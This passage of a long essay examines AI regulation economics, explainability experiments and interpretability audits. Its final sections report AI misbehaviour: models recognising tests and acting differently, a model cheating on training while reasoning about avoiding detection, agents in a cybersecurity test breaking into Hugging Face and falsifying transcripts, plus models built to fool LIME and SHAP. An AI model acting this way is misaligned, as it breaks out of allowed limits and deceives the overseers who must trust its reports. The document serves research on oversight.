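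This is good evidence against limiting lenders to a handful of variables, but weaker evidence against readable models in general. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so most of the simple model's disadvantage came from its few variables and not from its form. The targeted audit also made the complex model less accurate, leaving it only as accurate as a regression that used only a commercial credit score.

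In a second test, the regulator cared about recessions. Blattner and colleagues had to simulate one by assuming that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. The targeted audit barely improved on the general one, with an error in bad times of 0.1555 against 0.1564, because similar variables served both purposes. The practical case for targeting therefore rests mainly on the test of group differences.

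The theory assumes that the regulator knows which distortion to suspect and receives an accurate description of the lender's model. It also assumes that the lender, even if it disagrees with the regulator, does not make its model harder to inspect.

### Audits that reward opacity

A company with something to hide might do exactly that. In *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022), a firm runs an algorithm that may misbehave, for example by discriminating, possibly without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how much to spend on compliance, which determines the probability *p* that the algorithm behaves properly. The regulator sees neither choice and decides how often to audit. The firm tries to minimise

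cost of changing explainability + cost of compliance + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *η* × *F*

The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance *m* of an audit, the chance *η* that the audit detects the misconduct, and the fine *F*.

Explainability makes compliance cheaper by helping the firm find faults in its own model, but it may also help the auditor find them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of misconduct, the regulator audits half the time, and the fine is £100 million. If audits detect 30% of misconduct in an opaque model and 80% in an explainable one, the expected fine is £3 million for the opaque model and £8 million for the explainable one. The firm then does better with the opaque model unless explainability saves it more than £5 million elsewhere. It may even profit from making the algorithm harder to understand than it would have been without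 regulation. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), likewise concludes that audits may encourage firms to use opaque models.

The effect disappears if explainability does not help the auditor, in which case audits always encourage firms to understand their own models. This is one reason to follow Hinton's advice to judge systems by performance, since an inspector who tests only a model's outputs gives the firm little reason to obscure its workings.

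Mandatory disclosure can help or backfire. Suppose firms must reveal how explainable their models are before the regulator decides whom to audit. The regulator may conclude that a firm with an explainable model takes compliance seriously, and audit it less. But it may instead audit that firm more because the audit is more likely to succeed, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism". If the regulator in the example audited explainable models 75% of the time, the expected fine would rise from £8 million to £12 million. Disclosure is most likely to backfire in this way when fines are small and explainability does little to reduce the cost of compliance.

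A minimum standard of explainability would stop firms from hiding, but Lambin and Raizonville concede that someone would first have to define and measure explainability precisely. Another remedy is to make the firm prove that its algorithm behaved properly. They do not model this, but they expect it to strengthen the incentive considerably because an opaque model would be hard to defend.

They also suggest that no audits might be better than audits that backfire. This is less convincing, because without the threat of a fine, the firm in their model makes no effort to comply. Its algorithm would be easier to understand, but the firm would have no reason to fix any problems it found.

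### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

Most banks and other deployers buy at least some of their AI, so the company that could make a model safer is often not the one harmed when it fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a large language model and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Safety here means fewer ordinary accidents, such as a toxic reply or bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. In the main version, only the deployer faces fines or a damaged reputation when these accidents happen.

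The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately. Each deployer decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the deployers compete by choosing how much to sell. Producing one unit costs a deployer

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, *n*^β is the square root of *n*, so four times the data halves the safety-related cost. For example, if *b* is £8, this cost is £4 when *n* is 4, £2 when *n* is 16 and £1 when *n* is 64.

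At some point more data is not worth buying. Suppose *a* is £10, each unit of *n* adds 10 pence to the cost of each unit the deployer sells, and the deployer's old process, without AI, costs £15. With no minimum standard, the deployer would choose about 12 units of data, for a total cost of £13.51. A minimum standard of 16 would raise the cost only slightly, to £13.60. A standard of 64 would raise it to £17.40, and the deployer would go back to its old process. The example ignores access fees and competition, but Tsoy's full model gives similar results. In that model, minimum standards never reduce safety, and they raise it if they are high enough. Strict standards cut profits, and if they are too strict, deployers reject the AI or the provider leaves the market.

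The provider may invest too little in safety because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a £6 million safety programme at the provider would save each of ten deployers £1 million on its own safety training. The industry would gain £4 million overall. But each deployer negotiates alone and, if bargaining power is equal, would pay the provider only half its saving in higher fees. The provider would collect £5 million, less than the programme costs, so it would decline. All ten deployers would be willing to pay £700,000 each for the programme, but separate negotiations do not produce that deal. Tsoy suggests subsidising the provider, which taxes on the industry could partly fund. Deployers might also solve the problem by negotiating as a group, where competition law permits it.

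In this example the provider's failure wastes money but does not make the final product less safe, because the deployers fill the gap. Suppose each deployer wants an effective total of 100 units of data. If the provider contributes 40, the deployer adds 60. If a regulator makes the provider contribute 70, the deployer adds only 30, and the public is no safer than before. A standard for the provider improves the final product only if it exceeds the total deployers would have reached anyway. If the provider already contributes so much that deployers add nothing, any further increase makes the public safer.

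Competition encourages deployers to invest in safety, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Deployers therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but this may still be too little for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. When an appendix includes this harm, the result is ambiguous, because safer products also sell more, and more sales can mean more accidents.

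Liability may improve safety less than its supporters hope. If a legislature moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and neither side invests more in safety. New liability raises safety if training can prevent most of the harm, but otherwise it may mainly shrink the market and, with it, the money available for safety.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that decline smoothly as training data increases, so the analysis doesn't apply to the disasters that worry Russell and Bengio. Tsoy also assumes that enforcement is perfect and that more safety training never makes a model worse. The second assumption is doubtful for adversarial robustness, because in the credit experiment, training a network against one attack left it weaker against another.

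### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model a weak minimum standard is at worst useless. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that it can do harm. Their regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the deployer or both. The provider and the deployer then agree how to share revenue. The provider builds the technology to a safety level *s*₀, and the deployer raises it to *s*₁. In the simplest version customers pay *r* for each unit of final safety. If the two companies split the revenue equally,

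provider's profit = ½*rs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²

deployer's profit = ½*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. The table sets *r* to 2 and both costs to 1, and keeps the split at half each.

| Rule | Safety added by provider | Safety added by deployer | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
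| Deployer must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Provider must reach 0.6 and deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, the provider works on safety because a safer product earns more. If the law requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.9, the provider can do nothing and still collect half the revenue. The deployer does all the safety work and stays in business only because it still makes a small profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 for the deployer alone makes the product less safe. A minimum somewhat above 1 makes it safer, but the provider does just enough safety work to keep the deployer from quitting, and the deployer makes no profit.

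With a safety minimum for each company, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each does too little safety work on its own because it keeps only half of what that work brings in. A rule that binds both assures each company that the other will do its part. Laufer and colleagues also give an example with one provider and three deployers, in which regulating only the deployers lowered safety in two of the three markets.

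Tsoy attributes the different results to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters as well. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split before the provider does its safety work, so a provider that does nothing keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so a deployer that has to do more of the safety work itself will pay less for access. If this is right, weak rules are most dangerous where providers' prices do not fall when a model gets less safe. Data on access fees could test this.

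### Designing a demand

Together these models support placing requirements on both the provider and the deployer. For a credit model, a regulator could require the provider to pass robustness tests on the product it sells, and the bank to pass them on the version it uses. A required minimum below what companies already achieve is useless in Tsoy's model and can be harmful in Laufer and colleagues', while an extreme one can empty the market. A regulator therefore needs to know how safe current products are before it sets a minimum, which is a good reason to start by requiring companies to publish test results. Lambin and Raizonville's warning about disclosure concerns publishing how easy a model is to inspect, so it does not directly apply to test results.

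In the economic models, asking a specific question works better than demanding a full explanation. A regulator worried about discrimination could ask how a company's model treats the variables that differ most between groups, and refuse to approve the model if the company cannot answer. A company with an opaque model would then lose its market instead of avoiding a fine. Complex models could still be approved, because the descriptions in Blattner and colleagues' test require only the model's inputs and scores, which the owner of any credit model can produce.

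Large customers could write the same terms into their contracts. They would have more influence as a group, since a single bank that persuades its supplier to improve a shared model also improves it for the bank's rivals.

Models of this kind cannot show that a demand is worth its cost, because that depends on quantities that somebody has to measure, such as Tsoy's β. If β is 0.5, four times the data halves the safety-related cost. If it is 0.1, four times the data reduces that cost by only 13%, and halving it takes about a thousand times the data. The value of β can therefore decide whether a company can afford to meet a standard. These models also cannot show whether real buyers would pay for safety or explanations. Researchers have begun to study that question in a simulated AI market with human participants.

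The models also treat explainability and safety as things a company can increase by spending more. That may not be true of explainability for large neural networks.

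## Experiments on explanations of individual decisions

Economists can assume in their models that an explanation is accurate and benefits somebody. Researchers have tested both assumptions on models that score people or cases, such as loan applicants, students and patients. An inherently interpretable model may be less accurate than an opaque one. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model may misdescribe what the model did, and even a correct explanation may not help its reader.

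### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin argues that readable models can be just as accurate on tabular data, citing the seizure score and a 2018 competition that used loan records from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible. According to Rudin, newer algorithms have since used the same records to produce models that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning. One reason is that default is partly a matter of chance. If two applicants have identical records and only one repays, even a complex model cannot get both right.

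An advocate chose those two cases. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a broader comparison on nearly 100 datasets, covering problems such as bankruptcy prediction and medical diagnosis. On almost 70% of them, using a model with a few rules or a simple formula did not reduce accuracy. That is a good reason to try the simple model first, though it did reduce accuracy on about three datasets in ten.

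How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model can depend on how one measures accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained seven types of model for two public tasks: flagging Portuguese students who were likely to fail, and flagging houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. In both tasks the best black box classified 89% of cases correctly and the best interpretable model 88%. But the assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they needed as many as possible of the top-ranked quarter to be worth at least that much. On that measure the black box scored 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. With about 21,600 houses, the interpretable model would lead to roughly 380 more wasted visits. For the students, there was no difference on this measure.

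Newer evidence is less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark for tabular data, and its first results put linear models far below boosted trees. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a leaderboard from autumn 2026 with 99 entries on 51 datasets. It includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a readable model much more flexible than an index card. An EBM learns a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, then adds up the values, so a person can inspect every curve. The leaderboard uses chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for each loss.

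| Method | Rating for predicting categories, such as default or no default | Rating for predicting quantities, such as a price |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM (readable curves) | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Lending, bail and diagnosis mostly involve predicting categories, where the EBM does better. Its rating there implies that LightGBM would beat it on about two datasets in three, and Kumo-Tabular on about 97 in 100. But ratings don't measure the size of each win. On average, the lowest error that any method achieved on a dataset was 22% below the EBM's, 19% below LightGBM's and 6% below Kumo-Tabular's. Using an EBM instead of boosted trees therefore raises error only slightly, but using one instead of the best foundation model raises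 it considerably more. The EBM entry is also a blend of several EBMs, which is harder to interpret than a single one.

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developer trains once, often on artificial tables. It then uses a customer's past records to predict new cases without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that such models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs sells a 220-million-parameter model of this kind, but the independent entries on the leaderboard support the same conclusion. *TabTune* (2025) reported a typical gain over boosted trees of 2 to 4 percentage points. Rudin claimed in 2023 that interpretable models were as accurate as opaque ones, but the opaque models were weaker then.

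The new models do not always perform best. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that open-source versions did well with up to 100,000 rows of training data but did worse than tuned traditional methods on larger tables and when predicting for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs says its latest model has narrowed these gaps. On some problems, the new models offer no meaningful improvement. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.843 and the best foundation model 0.844. The EBM took a tenth of a second to process 88,413 people, while the foundation model needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Target leakage occurs when inputs give away the answer, which can make a model look far more accurate than it will be in use. A hospital should rule this out before paying for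 a supplier's advertised advantage.

A regulator therefore can't use a general law of accuracy to decide whether a particular bank needs a black box. The bank has to compare the black box with more than one kind of readable model on its own records. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting categories, it found no stable ranking and no reliable way to tell in advance which method would do best. A rule like Rudin's would have to name several methods that a company must try before it can claim the exemption. Trying them would take some computing time, since the methods that search for the smallest models were slow to train.

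If a readable model is 2 percentage points less accurate, a lender with 100,000 applicants would misclassify 2,000 more of them. Whether that is too many depends on what the lender and its applicants gain from a readable model, and on whether a post-hoc explanation of the more accurate model would give them the same benefit.

### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP is one of the most popular methods of post-hoc explanation. It produces a feature attribution, a set of numbers for how much each input raised or lowered one score. It calculates these numbers with a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model gives the average applicant an 80% chance of repaying, but gives an applicant with a low income and high debts a 50% chance. SHAP divides the 30-point drop between income and debts.

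It starts with the average and reveals the applicant's real values one at a time. Suppose the model predicts 70% given only the income and 75% given only the debts.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debts | −10 | −20 |
| Debts first, then income | −25 | −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The order matters because a low income does more damage when debts are high. SHAP averages over every possible order, which ensures that the parts add up to the whole drop. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations of revealed and hidden values, so the software usually has to sample them or take shortcuts.

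Hiding a value is difficult because most models cannot run with an input missing. To predict from debts alone, SHAP fills in incomes from other people and averages the results, and somebody has to choose those people. For example, a simple model might add 2 points for each £1,000 of income and subtract 3 for each £1,000 of debt. The applicant earns £24,000 and owes £10,000. Applicants on average earn £34,000 and owe £6,000, so compared with all applicants, income accounts for −20 points and debt for −12. Applicants under 30 earn £26,000 and owe £6,000 on average. Compared with them, income accounts for only −4 points and debt still accounts for −12, so debt becomes the main reason for the refusal.

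The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same in both cases, and both sets of numbers are correct, but they come from different comparisons. This model is completely readable, so the ambiguity does not come from complexity. An applicant who receives only the attribution has to accept the bank's choice of comparison, whereas having the formula would let them make either one.

Other methods involve similar choices. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results, so the explanation depends on how it alters the copies. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. If this applicant missed the pass mark by 12 points, either £6,000 more income or £4,000 less debt would have been enough.

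In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods of explaining individual predictions on four datasets, including records of German loan applicants. The methods frequently disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the model's prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had met such disagreements in their own work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

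### When the explainer has something to lose

Disagreement does little harm to a developer who is looking for faults in a model and can try several methods. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative context, because whoever produces the explanation wants it to be informative. A refused loan is an adversarial context, because the applicant may want to challenge the decision and the bank would prefer an explanation that gives no grounds for a challenge. In the example above, a bank that feared a complaint about its treatment of low earners could compare the applicant with people under 30 and report, without lying, that the problem was debt.

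Outsiders would struggle to catch this. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who sees only decisions and explanations can at most check whether the two are consistent. An examiner who can query the model freely would do better to test its decisions directly, which makes the explanations redundant. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the company any discretion should forbid black-box models and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

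A company could also design a model to mislead these explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that were designed to discriminate, for example by race when predicting reoffending. LIME and SHAP learn about a model by feeding it artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise those records and made the model discriminate only when the detector classified a record as real. The explanations then tended to attribute the model's decisions to harmless inputs. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, but it could still be fooled.

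A regulator could reduce the honest kind of manipulation by prescribing the explanation method and the comparison group. This would not stop Slack and colleagues' trick, because a company could use the published method to recognize when its model is being tested. A summary fitted to the scores of real applicants is safer, since the model has to treat those people as it normally does. Blattner and colleagues tested audits of this kind, in which the regulator chose what to measure. However, these audits describe the model as a whole and don't explain individual refusals.

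Rudin calls LIME and SHAP untrustworthy in general, but the evidence better supports the narrower criticism by Bordt and colleagues. An attribution correctly answers a question that somebody chose, but it becomes unreliable when that person has a stake in the answer.

### Do explanations help people decide?

In many of these systems a person makes the final decision, and the hope is that an explanation will show that person when to trust the model. Hatherley and colleagues' defence of interpretable medical AI rests on a similar hope. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's formula while others saw a black box. The model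 appeared to use either two inputs or eight.

People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely, although they would have done better on typical apartments by accepting them. To test whether people would catch errors, the experiment included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that figure on the screen corrected the prediction less than people who saw the black box.

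This probably happened because the formula took up people's attention. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another version, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. Both remedies take little effort, and neither requires an interpretable model.

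Bell and colleagues also tested understanding, with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Participants predicted a model's output for a given student or house and named its most important input. They did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the input at the top was the most important, which was not always true. Everyone received a list of how important each input was, so the result does not show that a black box is as easy to understand as a formula. The black box in the survey was a random forest, which in the housing task had no advantage over the decision tree on the top-ranked quarter. A different model gained the 7 points there, and nobody tested whether people understood it.

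*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies, which had seemed more encouraging, used AI that did better than people working alone or with its help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone spotted 87%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would have raised their scores, whether or not it told them anything true.

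Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 users. On beer reviews, people working alone judged the sentiment correctly 82% of the time, and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Book reviews and law-school entrance questions gave the same overall result, even when a person had written the explanations. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped slightly when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see.

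Most of those users were online workers without special training, but doctors have similar trouble. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

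| AI advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models often pointed to areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Yet they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, and even that may have been chance. A better kind of explanation might do more, since a heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, and the doctor has to work out why. But the heat maps mostly failed when the model was biased, which is when a hospital would most want an explanation to work.

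*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI alone. Whether the AI explained its decisions made no significant difference. The average covers very different tasks and explanations, so some designs may help, but a legislator cannot assume that adding explanations to a system will make its users more accurate.

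Language models easily produce fluent explanations, which may worsen the problem. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers even when the extra length did not make them more accurate.

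Deliberately deceptive explanations can also persuade people. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which a language model argued that true headlines were false and false ones true. These explanations changed beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than a wrong label with no explanation. The experiment tested headlines rather than loan decisions, but it adds to Bordt and colleagues' worry, because anyone with a stake in the decision can now produce a persuasive story for every refusal at almost no cost.

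### What an explanation rule can still do

The case for explanations is strongest when people want to contest a decision, although the experiments above hardly test this use, because their participants were mostly decision-makers or advisers rather than people a model had turned down. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal first needs the facts that the model used. If the bank recorded an income of £24,000 when the applicant earns £42,000, a list of inputs exposes the mistake without any explanation of how the model works. An applicant may also want to know what to change. For this purpose, a counterfactual has an advantage over an attribution, because a regulator can make it binding. If the bank says that £4,000 less debt would have been enough, the law could require it to approve the application once the applicant has paid off that amount, provided nothing else has changed. The bank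 would then lose money if it gave a false answer for convenience.

Neither of these shows that the refusal was fair. Some laws that require reasons are also meant to combat discrimination, but a woman who learns that her income was too low cannot tell whether the bank accepted men with the same income. Finding bias requires comparing many applicants, and a company's own explanations can hide it, as Slack and colleagues showed. A regulator would learn more from access to the model and permission to test it. Explanations remain useful to a company's staff when they honestly want to find a problem, and a rule could require them to look. That rule would still need to be backed by an outside test, since Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led even data scientists to trust faulty models too much.

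Timing seems to matter for catching errors. The researchers who found the false rule about asthma had time to read their model before anyone used it and knew enough medicine to see the rule was dangerous. A clinician with a heat map and a patient waiting is in a worse position to catch such an error. Requiring a readable model, or at least a thorough review of an opaque one, therefore makes more sense as a check before deployment than as an aid to each decision. For individual decisions, the experiments give more support to a confidence score, a warning about unusual cases and a first judgement made without the AI.

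Any of these might fail with a particular group of users, so a hospital buying a diagnostic system could ask the supplier for a trial like Jabbour and colleagues', with clinicians similar to those who will use the system and some deliberately wrong advice. The trial would measure how many of the bad recommendations the clinicians caught. A supplier could not improve that number just by writing a more convincing explanation.

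## Tests of whether researchers can see inside large models

A regulator examining a credit model knows its inputs because somebody chose them, whereas a general-purpose language model accepts any text. A SHAP-style attribution would score each word but reveal little about how the model got from the question to the answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace that process inside the network. A law could rely on it only if its methods find real problems and somebody outside the company can check that they do.

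### Finding features

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) in its input into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network changes the list. Researchers call these numbers activations. A company can record all of them, but working out what they represent is hard.

A natural first step is to examine single neurons, each of which is one position in the list of numbers a layer computes. Early work on image models found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. Amodei writes that most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

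Imagine a model with two neurons and three concepts. It stores "Texas" as (1, 0), "basketball" as (0, 1) and "capital city" as (1, 1). A researcher who sees the activations (2, 2) cannot tell whether the text concerns a capital city or basketball in Texas. To separate such patterns, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations.
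2. They train the autoencoder to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary, using as few patterns as it can.
3. For each pattern, they collect the passages where it is strongest, and a person or another AI model describes what those passages have in common.
4. They strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.

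Researchers call a pattern that matches a concept a feature. The second step minimises

rebuilding error + *λ* × total strength of the patterns used

where *λ* sets how strongly the training discourages long explanations. In the example, "capital city" accounts for (2, 2) with a total strength of 2, while "Texas" plus "basketball" needs 4, so the autoencoder chooses "capital city". If the text was about basketball in Texas, it has chosen wrongly. That is why the fourth step matters. Anthropic's best-known demonstration of it was "Golden Gate Claude", a model in which researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

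Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024. Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

### Tracing circuits

A circuit is a chain of features that leads from a model's input to its output. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might have memorised the answer or might work it out in steps. In Claude, the "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature through a circuit for "located within", and then "Texas" and "capital" together activated "Austin".

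Researchers can test this account by replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California. If they have read the circuit correctly, the model should then answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, or 62 questions. They traced the change to a feature associated with refusal, which kept the model from attending to the correct option. Weakening that feature brought accuracy back to 93%, or 120 questions. Guessing would give about 50%, so the drop to 48.1% fits a model being unable to identify the right answer better than it fits one deliberately picking the wrong answer.

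Goel and colleagues present this work as preliminary, but a regulator could use this sort of evidence because it addresses a specific question and another team could repeat the work. Researchers are much further from a full account of a model. By 2025 they had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

### Looking for a planted flaw

Knowing some of a model's features and circuits is useful to a regulator only if it helps someone find an unknown fault. Anthropic tested this in 2025. A red team deliberately introduced a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several blue teams tried to find it. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This does not show that the tools were necessary, since a team can also find a flaw by questioning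 the model or searching its training data.

Access to the training data mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that when interpretability tools helped auditors in earlier experiments, they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour to the data that caused it. An outside inspector may never see that data, and a flaw may not come from any particular part of it.

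The newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in ordinary English. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on the theory that a description missing something important will not be enough to rebuild the original. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being faithful.

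Anthropic then repeated the search for a planted flaw, this time with AI agents as the auditors. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To succeed, an auditor had to identify the motivation and not just the habits. When auditors had no access to the training data, those with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while those without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

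That is a large improvement, but the success rate is still low. Repeating the audit would be of limited help because a real audit has no answer key. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 attempts would include at least one correct answer about 94% of the time, but somebody would still have to identify it among 20 reports, most of them wrong.

Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and Anthropic itself calls the test a toy model. A regulator running such a test would need to include some models with no planted flaw. Otherwise an auditor who reported a flaw in every model would look better than one who was usually right.

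### What companies did with their findings

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of two models before release, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One test checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the NLA descriptions contained signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, although it never mentioned this in writing. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but under 1% in real conversations, which suggests that the method was not finding such signs regardless of context.

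This complicates Hinton's advice to judge systems by what they do. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good results may not carry over to ordinary use. A regulator could use the model's activations to identify which test results to distrust, a more modest goal than explaining the whole model. Anthropic treats single NLA descriptions with caution because some contain invented details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions, then try to confirm them by other methods.

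When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, NLA descriptions indicated that it was reasoning internally about how to avoid detection. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model had inferred it from context. A bank worried about discrimination might want to check for such inferences in a chatbot that advises borrowers.

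In its account of these audits, Anthropic does not mention stopping or delaying any release because of an NLA finding. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", but attributed the change to incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic released both versions, with direct access to Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted users.

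Interpretability played even less of a role after the most serious incident of the year. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability in the reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either.

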